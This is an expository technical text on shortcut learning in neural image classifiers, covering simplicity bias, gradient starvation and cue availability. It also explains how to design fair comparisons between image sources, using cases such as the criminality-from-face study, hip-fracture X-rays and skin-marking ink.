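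A fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied overwhelmingly on colour. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the class, size took its place. In a similar test on photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These three cues together did not account for the networks' full accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

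Scimeca and colleagues explain this order of preference by the loss surface, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the network's weights. Many settings solve the ambiguous training set, some by colour and others by shape or size. The colour solutions lay in wide, flat regions and the orientation solutions in narrow, steep ones. To measure the width, the team shifted the weights of a network that used one cue by a random amount, then retrained it on the ambiguous set. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while the others gradually switched to colour. The team concludes that colour solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, which makes training more likely to end in one.

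This measurement partly repeats the original finding, because it relies on retraining on the ambiguous set, the same procedure that had favoured colour. The widths also rank shape ahead of size, although ResNet20 had relied more on size than on shape.

The team's deeper explanation is that simple rules take up more of the parameter space. As a rough measure of a cue's complexity, they looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could memorise its labels with under 1% error. The network needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference exactly, but four cues have only 24 possible orders, so the match could be a coincidence. Different cues might also be simple for a different family of networks.

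### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even where complex ones would also work. Researchers often credit it for large networks' good performance on new data, since such networks could otherwise memorise their training sets. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied its drawbacks with artificial data. They measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The simplest feature needs a single threshold, with one class above it and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

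Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with those of randomly chosen examples. This breaks the feature's link with the label but keeps its overall distribution. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the one simple feature, but didn't change when they randomised all the complex features, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

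The team repeated the test with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. Accuracy could explain this result, because the digits are easier to classify perfectly, but another experiment shows that it doesn't explain the reliance on simple features in general. In that experiment, the simple feature was right for 95% of examples and each complex feature was right for all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions without learning the better features.

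It is unclear how far these results extend to ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such studies use semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition. The result on digits and vehicles is also disputed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the top-ranked components of trained networks do respond to the vehicle half. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can encode the vehicle without using it to produce its answer.

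### Predictive cues and easy cues

The rule for classifying pictures by a pattern may be equally simple whether the pattern fills the picture or sits in one corner, but the larger pattern gives the network a stronger signal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

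Researchers generated each example from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature, which they mixed into a list of 100 numbers. A feature's predictivity was the share of examples in which its sign matched the label. To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor before mixing. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, because even an ideal classifier may rely partly on an informative shortcut.

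When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was only 85% predictive but 64 times as strong, they still relied on it too much. The bias grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in linear ones.

An approximate analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a rule for the trade-off between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The more available feature has more influence if its product $a\mu$ is also larger. A feature with 90% predictivity has $\mu = 1.28$ and one with 85% has $\mu = 1.04$, so amplifying the less predictive feature about 24% more should be enough to outweigh the five-point difference. However, the effect first appears in a ninth derivative,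 so the rule predicts the direction of the preference better than its size.

A cue can be more available, or easier for a network to extract, because it covers more of the image. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds and widespread textures. The team also trained networks to classify birds on land or water backgrounds. Accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. Without these interventions, the argument would be circular, because the network's reliance on a cue would be the only evidence that the cue is easy to extract.

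### How an easy cue slows the learning of a harder one

A network initially learns a more available cue faster, and gradient descent can then keep that cue ahead of the others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. A model with two weights is enough to show it.

Suppose that texture and shape match the label in every training picture, but the texture signal is three times as strong, so $x_t = 3y$ and $x_s = y$. A logistic model gives the score $f = w_t x_t + w_s x_s$, and the margin is $m = 3w_t + w_s$ for every picture. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights grow at the rates

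$$\frac{dw_t}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both rates contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This factor starts at one half and shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so once texture has made the model confident, the shape weight almost stops growing too. The table compares this model with one that has only the shape cue. Both models start with zero weights and train for 10 units of time.

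| | Trained on shape only | Trained on both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Shape weight $w_s$ | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| Texture weight $w_t$ | – | 1.37 |
| Probability of the wrong label in training | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Probability of the right label from shape alone | 90% | 61% |
| Probability of the shape's label when the cues conflict | – | 2.5% |

With both cues present, the shape weight would take nearly 300 million units of time to reach 2.18. The model has learned a little about shape, but texture outweighs it whenever the two cues conflict.

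Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that a cue's frequency can have a similar effect. In their theorem, one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in a tenth of them, and neither occurs in the other class. If training stops when the network's confidence is 99.99% on every example in the class, its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%. They also trained a network on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. It scored 100% on photographs altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones. This is good evidence that it relied on brightness, though simplicity bias would predict the same result.

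Testing a remedy aimed at the mechanism gives more specific evidence. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which discourages the network from becoming extremely confident from one cue. In one test, a ResNet-50 classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark in photographs, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. The remedy raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This fits the theory, although this version of the remedy had four settings to tune.

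The paper's experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence. The remedy raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% when the link between colour and label was reversed. But some labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of labels, while colour matched 80% to 90% of those in the training set. Relying on colour therefore gave a lower training loss than relying on shape, whether or not training also starved the shape cue.

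### Why exceptions may not be enough

The texture cue in the worked example had no exceptions, but a network can also learn a shortcut that fails on some training pictures, even though the high loss on those pictures should push it towards the intended feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that this can happen even with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained one on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always gave the correct label, another was ten times as strong but right only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model labelled all the training examples correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on new examples in which the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

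Puli and colleagues trace this to which solution cross-entropy training favours when several fit the training data perfectly. In a linear model, training approaches the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A strong shortcut needs only a small weight, and a model with many noise inputs can memorise a few exceptions to the shortcut using small weights too. This combination can require smaller weights overall than relying on the feature that is always right. Shah and colleagues' networks may have memorised their exceptions for a similar reason. Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

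Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models nearly unbiased. Their classes overlapped, and their main experiments had no extra noise inputs that a model could use to memorise exceptions. In that case the loss has one best solution, and making a feature ten times as strong only makes its weight ten times smaller. Many solutions could separate Puli and colleagues' classes perfectly, so which one the model learned depended on the size of the weights.

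*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a simple nonlinear network learns a shortcut first and that the shortcut then suppresses the intended feature. The intended rule compares two inputs, while the shortcut is a single input. Even with enough data to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent, the network gets nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that if this share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the intended rule too, while retaining the shortcut.

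More data can also help, provided that it contains exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For $N$ examples, a rule costs

$$C + N \cdot D$$

bits, where $C$ is the length of the rule and $D$ is the average extra cost of each label because the rule is imperfect. Suppose that a colour rule is right 90% of the time, which gives $D = 0.47$, and that a perfect shape rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe. The shape rule becomes cheaper after about 10,700 examples. If the colour rule is also perfect, no amount of data makes the shape rule cheaper. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between features much as the theory predicts. The theory also has a less welcome implication, which is that very large datasets can favour complex but unreliable cues,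 such as a long list of watermarks.

### Varying how often the cue matches the label

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, controlled the share of exceptions directly. They gave each picture an artificial texture that matched its class with probability $p$ and otherwise came from a different class. They also expressed $p$ as mutual information, the number of bits that the texture $T$ reveals about the label $Y$. With $K$ equally common classes,

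$$I(Y;T) = p\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, $p = 0.1$ means the texture matches the class no more often than chance. Both logarithms are then zero, so the texture provides 0 bits. At $p = 1$, the second term is zero, and the texture provides all $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits needed to identify the class. At $p = 0.5$, the sum is $1.16 - 0.42 = 0.74$ bits, so a texture that matches the class half the time provides less than a quarter of the information that a perfect one does.

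The team tested each model on four kinds of picture. Matched pictures have the same link between texture and class as the training pictures, while conflict pictures have a texture that training linked to a different class. For the two suppression tests, the team weakened or removed the texture in one set of pictures and made the object hard to recognise in the other.

In the largest comparison, Park and colleagues left the image encoders unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of each. They used ten representations for handwritten digits and seven for CIFAR-10 photographs, including raw pixels and pretrained networks. The table gives average results on the conflict pictures. In the "degraded" condition, the training pictures were poor quality, but the texture still matched every label.

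| $p$ | Bits | Digits: chose object | Digits: chose texture | CIFAR-10: chose object | CIFAR-10: chose texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 58.9% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 56.8% | 9.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 50.5% | 17.4% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 1.00, degraded | 3.32 | 3.8% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

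At $p = 0.1$, the classifiers chose the texture's class about as often as any other wrong class, so the texture had little effect. Reliance on the texture rose gradually up to $p = 0.75$ and then jumped. Matched accuracy rose as conflict accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, matched accuracy went from 57.9% at $p = 0.1$ to 100% at $p = 1$, so the most texture-dependent classifiers would have scored highest on an ordinary test.

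The suppression tests measure how well classifiers work without the texture, which the conflict test does not. When the team removed the texture from CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 65.9% for classifiers trained at $p = 0.1$ and 62.7% for those trained at $p = 0.75$, although the second group chose the texture much more often in a conflict. At $p = 1$, accuracy without the texture fell to 35.6%.

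Degrading the pictures did not prevent shortcut learning, because the texture still predicted the label. Lower overall accuracy does not explain this result. With one encoder, ViT-B/16, matched accuracy was 89.4% at $p = 0.5$ and 89.1% in the degraded condition, but conflict accuracy was 72.5% at $p = 0.5$ and only 3.7% in the degraded condition. The conditions also kept the same order in conflict accuracy when the team made the texture fainter or stronger. With the faintest texture, conflict accuracy was 70.4% for $p = 0.1$ and 28.2% for $p = 1$.

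However, the conflict test was newer to some classifiers than to others, because nine in ten training pictures were conflict pictures at $p = 0.1$ and none were at $p = 1$. The results are therefore strong evidence that exceptions in the training data reduce reliance on a cue, but not evidence about *early* learning, since these classifiers trained in a single stage.

#### Does early training have a lasting effect?

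To test the effect of training order, Park and colleagues trained whole networks at different values of $p$ and then fine-tuned them on data in which texture was a strong shortcut. On digits, some of the early benefit remained after one epoch (one pass through the data) of fine-tuning. At that point, a small CNN first trained at $p = 0.25$ had a conflict accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 12.5% for one first trained at $p = 0.75$.

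The benefit disappeared much faster on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, networks trained at $p = 0.1$ classified 30.5% of conflict pictures by object and 6.8% by texture. After one epoch of fine-tuning, they classified 4.7% by object and 82.7% by texture. After 48 epochs, every network classified every conflict picture by texture, whatever its early training. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep the shortcut unreliable throughout later training too.

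### Architecture, data or order of training?

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference for easy cues comes from the network itself. Hermann and colleagues regard it as a basic property of deep nonlinear networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that found simplicity bias even in networks with random weights and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Puli and colleagues attribute the preference to the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent, because they found it in a linear model. Architecture can affect how strong the preference is. In Park and colleagues' digit experiment, after early training at $p = 1$ and one epoch of fine-tuning, the small CNN had a conflict accuracy of 3.2%, while a small attention-based network had 48.0%.

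There is also good evidence that the training data matter. With the architecture unchanged, tying JPEG settings to classes made a ResNet-50 sensitive to compression, and changing the augmentation altered how much networks relied on texture. But Scimeca and colleagues' networks relied on colour even when the data favoured no cue. The relative importance of the data and the learner probably depends on the number of exceptions. With no exceptions, which cue the network uses depends entirely on the learner, while at $p = 0.1$ in a ten-class task, using the texture has no benefit.

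The effect of training order is the least understood. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that relatively little is known about how shortcuts develop during training, and reports that reliance on them changes with batch size and random noise in the updates. Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result suggests that the most recent training data can dominate. Reversing their two stages, so that training on an unreliable texture comes last, would help show whether a network can lose a shortcut as quickly as it acquires one.

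## How is a fair comparison between two image sources designed?

In a 2020 paper, Hashemi and Hall reported that a neural network could tell the faces of "criminals" from those of "non-criminals" with 97% accuracy. They used 5,000 pictures for each label, so guessing would have scored about 50%. But all the "criminal" pictures were police mugshots from one American collection, and all the "non-criminal" pictures came from five other face datasets. A network could have scored 100% by recognising pictures from the mugshot collection, without learning anything about criminals.

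Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, list several confounds in these data, meaning properties that vary together with the label:

- One model of camera had digitised the mugshots from printed photographs, whereas various cameras had photographed the other people directly.
- The mugshots were PNG files and the other pictures were JPEGs.
- The mugshots were greyscale from the start, whereas Hashemi and Hall converted the other pictures from colour.

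Each of these differences matched the label perfectly. The network could also have used the digitising camera's noise pattern, which forensic examiners use to identify cameras.

As precautions, Hashemi and Hall cropped the pictures to the face, kept only neutral expressions and converted everything to greyscale at 128×128 pixels. When they repeated the experiment with men only, accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledged that the sources differed in camera, lighting and background, but thought these differences might have only "slightly contributed" to the result. Their data can't support that estimate, because no mugshot had the "non-criminal" label, so no analysis of these pictures can separate the effect of the face from the effect of the source.

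To show how easily a classifier can separate two face datasets, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from the mugshot collection and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They described each picture only by the directions of the edges in its small regions, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the pictures. It labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly. When they then gave it 689 faces from a third dataset, FERET, whose subjects probably had few or no convictions, it labelled 63% of them "criminal".

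The 95.86% shows that a score in that range is possible without any notion of criminality. It doesn't prove that the original network worked the same way, since one of the two datasets was different. We can infer little from the 63% about which cue the classifier used, because it had to assign every FERET picture to one of two datasets, neither of which the picture came from. But with a check of this kind, Hashemi and Hall would have seen that their labels might mean nothing outside the training sources.

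Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper on predicting labels from images if the pictures for different labels come entirely from different sources. This rule would have excluded an earlier study by Wu and Zhang, who reported 89.51% accuracy in distinguishing criminals from non-criminals in ordinary identity photographs, because the photographs of criminals came from the Chinese police and the others came from the web. The rule is easy to apply, but a dataset can pass it if only a few pictures break the pattern, and a source that matches the label 99% of the time is nearly as useful to a model as one that always does.

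Better sources would not have fixed the labels either, because American police take mugshots when they book someone after an arrest, whether or not that person has committed a crime. Hashemi and Hall later retracted their paper. The retraction notice cites the lack of ethics approval as the reason and does not mention the sources.

### When the source predicts the label 80% of the time

Most confounds are partial. Suppose a model has to detect a disease in 1,000 scans from hospital A, 80% of which are positive, and 1,000 scans from hospital B, 20% of which are positive. The dataset looks balanced because half of all the scans are positive, but a model that recognises only the hospital can still be right 80% of the time by labelling every scan from A positive and every scan from B negative.

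Let $q$ be the share of test scans that have the usual label for their source, which means positive in A or negative in B. If a model's accuracy is $a$ on these scans and $b$ on the others, its overall accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)b$$

The source-only model has $a = 100\%$ and $b = 0\%$, so its accuracy is $q$. The table compares it with two other models. One uses only the signs of disease and has $a = b = 89\%$. The other uses both the signs of disease and the source, and has $a = 95\%$ and $b = 65\%$.

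| Test scans | $q$ | Source only | Disease only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 80% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Labels balanced within each source | 50% | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Source and label agree | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Source and label conflict | 0% | 0% | 89% | 65% |

The last two models have the same accuracy on the natural mix, but their accuracy differs when the test set changes the link between source and label. Researchers therefore design comparisons to weaken or remove that link.

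### A common processing pipeline

The easiest precaution is to process all the pictures the same way, so that they have the same size, file format and colour mode. This prevents the researchers' own processing from adding a difference, but it doesn't remove differences that already existed. In the mugshot example, Hashemi and Hall's pictures were all 128×128 and greyscale, but the network could still have used traces of the camera or of earlier JPEG compression. In the hospital example, one surviving trace is enough for the source-only model to keep its 80%.

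Some steps only replace one difference with another. Cropping images to a fixed size avoids the traces of resizing, but Grommelt and colleagues point out that detectors of AI-generated images may then learn from the size of the objects. A house might fill the crop from a large photograph but only part of the crop from a small one. Processing images after they are collected also cannot change what they show. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* lists subject matter and the collection procedure among the properties that can reveal an image's label when real and generated images come through different pipelines.

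### Matching on measured confounds

If researchers have records about each picture, they can choose test pictures so that the recorded confounds are similar for both labels. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, with 23,557 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from a New York hospital system. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to describe each X-ray, then trained a simple classifier on the descriptions.

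The same descriptions also predicted whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority and which model of scanner was used. Badgeley and colleagues measured AUC (another name for AUROC), on which guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.78 for fractures, 0.79 for priority and 1.00 for scanner model. Fractures were more common with some scanners and some kinds of X-ray order, so the classifier might have detected them indirectly.

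To test this, the researchers kept all 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and chose about one normal X-ray to go with each. They measured how different two patients were by Gower's method, which averages the differences over $K$ variables:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k(i,j)$$

For a number such as age, $d_k$ is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the range in the data. For a category, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If two patients of the same sex are ten years apart in data where ages span a hundred years, and only one of them had a recent fall, the result is $(0 + 0.1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.37$. For each fracture, the researchers chose the most similar normal X-ray that they had not already used.

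Badgeley and colleagues made three test sets, each matched on more variables than the last, and one unmatched set with randomly chosen normal X-rays. The table combines the published AUCs with the error rates in their 2018 preprint.

| Test set | AUC | Fractures detected | Normal X-rays labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test X-rays | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
| Random normal X-rays | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
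| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Also matched on weight for height, pain and falls | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

The random set shows that the smaller number of X-rays didn't cause the decline. The fractures were the same throughout, and the classifier kept detecting about three quarters of them, but its response to the normal X-rays changed. With full matching, it labelled 63% of them as fractures, because they came from the kind of patient, scanner and department that usually went with a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had used these variables, rather than the bone, to predict fractures.

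Another possible explanation is that matching made the task harder. An X-ray of an old person who has just fallen may be difficult to read even without a fracture. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with another group's model, trained on Australian X-rays. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched sets, so matching doesn't necessarily make fractures undetectable. This evidence is limited because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on.

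The evidence also doesn't quite show that the New York classifier used only confounds. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC is 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with a weak ability to detect fractures. Adding the image to the hospital variables alone did not improve predictions, but adding it to both the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The image therefore seems to contain information that the records lack. This could be the fracture itself or a more accurate version of a recorded variable, since the researchers had to fill in missing values such as body mass index.

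Matching can control only for recorded variables. If Badgeley and colleagues had been able to match only on age and gender, they would have found an AUC of 0.76 and might have concluded that the classifier was not relying on shortcuts. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful checklist for medical images. It divides confounds into patient factors, which are demographic or anatomical, and environmental factors, which include objects and tags in the image, noise, motion and scanner settings.

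Equal averages may not be enough, either. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) found that a linear classifier could separate two sets of brain measurements that had the same average and differed only in how widely they varied. Studio and street photographs could likewise have the same average brightness but differ in how widely their brightness varies.

Discarding pictures to balance a confound can also make a model look better than it is. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) predicted gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. After balancing, accuracy was higher than it should have been, and simulations indicated that the discarded cases tended to be hard to classify. The paper also tested confound regression, which subtracts from each feature the part that the confound predicts. This made accuracy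 too low, sometimes significantly below chance. The problem disappeared when the regression was done within each round of cross-validation, which repeats training and testing with a different part of the data held out each time.

### Crossing source with label

In a crossed design, every source supplies every label in the same proportion, so identifying the source doesn't help a model predict the label, whichever of the source's properties it detects. Researchers therefore don't need to know what distinguishes hospital A's scans from hospital B's.

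In the hospital example, A has 800 positive and 200 negative scans, and B has 200 positive and 800 negative. Researchers can balance the data by keeping 200 scans for each combination of hospital and label, but this discards 1,200 of the 2,000 scans. It is better to collect more scans of the underrepresented combinations, if possible. The mugshot data could not be balanced by discarding images, because two of the four combinations of source and label did not exist.

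Crossing the test set reveals the source-only model's dependence on the source, because its accuracy drops to 50%. Crossing the training set prevents a model from lowering its loss by using the source alone. The model might still learn a separate rule for each hospital, and those rules could fail at a third one.

Researchers should also report accuracy for each of the four combinations of source and label, so that readers can compare cases where the two agree with cases where they conflict. Some differences in difficulty cancel out in this comparison. If all of A's scans are sharper, accuracy rises on both A's positives, which agree, and A's negatives, which conflict. The same happens if positives are easier to recognise at both hospitals, because one group of positives agrees and the other conflicts. But if A's positive patients have more advanced disease than B's, only one of the agreeing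 combinations becomes easier, and a model that ignores the source will appear to use it.

#### Crossing a processing step

Researchers can cross processing steps in the same way, even when they can't choose the source. Ricker and colleagues tested their three detectors of AI-generated images on every combination of JPEG quality for real and generated images, with 200 images of each kind. The detector trained with random compression of both classes was accurate for nearly all combinations. The other two were trained on data that deliberately linked compression to the label, and their accuracy varied widely across the combinations.

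An ordinary robustness test compresses both classes equally, which covers only the diagonal of this grid. Ricker and colleagues found that their two biased detectors gave very similar results there, although their biases were opposite. To see why, suppose one detector labels every compressed picture "real" and every uncompressed picture "generated", and another does the opposite. If all the test pictures are compressed, each detector gets one class completely right and the other completely wrong, so both score 50%. If only the real pictures are compressed, the first scores 100% and the second 0%.

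Juodelyte and colleagues deliberately built the conflicting case. They trained networks to find lung masses in chest X-rays and CT scans, and added a small tag, slight smoothing or faint noise to the positive training pictures with a probability between 0 and 1. In the conflict test, they put the cue in all the negative pictures instead. When the cue was a tag in CT scans, the AUC of a network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.84 to 0.02. An AUC that close to zero means the network nearly always scored a healthy picture with a tag above a diseased one without, much like the source-only model's 0%.

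The AUC of a network pretrained on medical images fell to 0.22 with the tag. With smoothing too slight for people to notice, its AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.60, while the AUC of the network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.70 to 0.01. The two kinds of network had performed about equally well on ordinary X-ray test sets.

The team also created a confound without editing images, by selecting patients so that being female was linked with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The difference between the two kinds of pretraining was smaller here, at 0.12 on average. Selecting real patients avoids artificial marks, but the cue is less specific because gender is associated with many differences in anatomy.

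#### When cross-validation undoes the balance

A balanced dataset can become unbalanced when researchers split it. Görgen and colleagues give an example from brain imaging, where the confound is the order of two conditions, P and Q. P comes first in two of the four runs, and Q comes first in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the scanner always measures 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. Each condition then has two 10s and two 20s, so comparing their averages correctly shows no difference.

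Suppose the researchers train a classifier on three runs and test it on the fourth. If they hold out a run in which P came first, the test values are 10 for P and 20 for Q. The training values are 10, 20 and 20 for P, and 20, 10 and 10 for Q. The classifier learns that high values indicate P, so it gets both test trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. Holding out one run of each order at a time would avoid this, since the two remaining runs would still be balanced.

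Accuracy well below chance is a warning sign that the classifier has found a regularity that reverses between training and testing. This could happen if researchers alternated which label they photographed first, then tested on one session at a time.

### Pairs that differ only in the cue

Crossed groups still contain different people or objects. A paired design avoids this by comparing two pictures of the same thing, one with the cue and one without. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before surgery, so the ink might be associated with melanoma in the training pictures. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas without and with ink, and also cropped the marked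 pictures to remove the ink.

| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles labelled benign (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Since the moles were the same, differences between patients can't explain the rise. This is strong evidence that the network's decisions depended on the ink. The change in AUC looks much less serious because ink raised the melanoma scores of both benign and malignant spots, which left most of their ranking intact. A clinic that used the network's usual cut-off would still have sent many more healthy people for treatment. With ink, the network detected only one more melanoma.

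In the hospital example, this would mean scanning every patient at both hospitals. The source-only model would classify each patient as positive at A and negative at B, a difference that no real disease could explain.

A paired design rules out more alternative explanations than matching or crossing, but not all of them. The second photograph of a mole may differ slightly in angle, lighting or pressure on the skin. Taking two unmarked photographs of each mole would show how much the scores vary for these reasons. The design also can't show how a model came to depend on a cue. The skin-marking paper suggests that ink was more common in the melanoma training pictures, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The result covers only one cue, so the network may also depend on others that were the same in both photographs.

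#### Approximate pairs

Researchers often can't photograph the same subject in both conditions. For predicting criminality from faces, Bowyer and colleagues suggest two more convincing designs. One compares identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. This controls for inherited appearance, but the twins' photographs would still need to come from the same source, or the police camera would be a confound again. The other design compares two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph, one with a record and one without, which controls for camera and lighting. They also doubt that any design could make the task work, because committing a crime causes no distinctive change in a face.

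Real and generated pictures of the same subject can still differ in size, format or composition. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) generated pictures from the captions of real ones, so that detectors could not rely on a difference in topics. A ResNet-50 scored 0.80 at telling them apart, but it may have used these other differences, so the score alone isn't evidence that it detected the generator's traces. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) reports that even after closer alignment, synthetic pictures had far more high-frequency detail than the real ones. A detector could use the amount of detail without recognising anything specific to the generator.

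#### Edits that add a cue

Editing an image to make a matched pair often changes more than the intended cue. Cropping the ink out of the skin pictures reduced the number of false alarms to 3, compared with 17 for the unmarked pictures. If cropping had removed only the ink, the two numbers should have matched. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin and made the mole larger in the frame, and either change could have helped the network. The unmarked pictures are therefore a better baseline than the cropped ones for measuring the effect of ink.

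An edit can preserve the confound it was meant to remove. Suppose hospital A prints its logo in a corner of each scan, and researchers hide the logo by filling the corner with smooth grey. The grey corner now identifies hospital A as reliably as the logo did, and the source-only model still scores 80%. The researchers should also fill the same corner of hospital B's scans. If they re-save the edited files, they should re-save the unedited ones with the same settings.

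Some cues have no obvious region to edit. A scanner affects the whole X-ray, and Badgeley and colleagues matched patients instead of obscuring the pixels that identify the scanner. A physical change, such as marking skin with ink, avoids digital editing marks but is possible only for some cues.

### Controls for the procedure itself

Even a carefully designed comparison can give a wrong answer if there is a mistake in the analysis. To check for this, Görgen and colleagues recommend running exactly the same analysis on data for which the right answer is known. In their brain-imaging example, people's reaction times might depend on trial order just as the scanner's measurements do. A researcher who compared average reaction times would find no difference between the conditions and might conclude that there was no problem. Running the cross-validated classifier on the reaction times would reveal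 the problem by giving 0% accuracy, as in the main analysis.

*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this approach to two confounds, sex and recruitment site. Besides predicting drinking from the brain scan, the researchers used the same method to predict each confound from the scan and drinking from each confound. A confound can help a model only if both of these additional predictions beat chance. In the hospital example, a classifier might identify the hospital from the scan with 100% accuracy, while the hospital predicts the disease with 80% accuracy. Crossing should reduce the 80% to 50% but needn't change the 100%.

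#### Same-source controls

A same-source control compares two random halves of one source. For example, researchers could randomly split one hospital's scans in half, train a classifier to tell the halves apart and test it on held-out scans. Its accuracy should be about 50%. If a significance test shows that accuracy is above chance, it means the procedure creates differences between the halves or leaks information.

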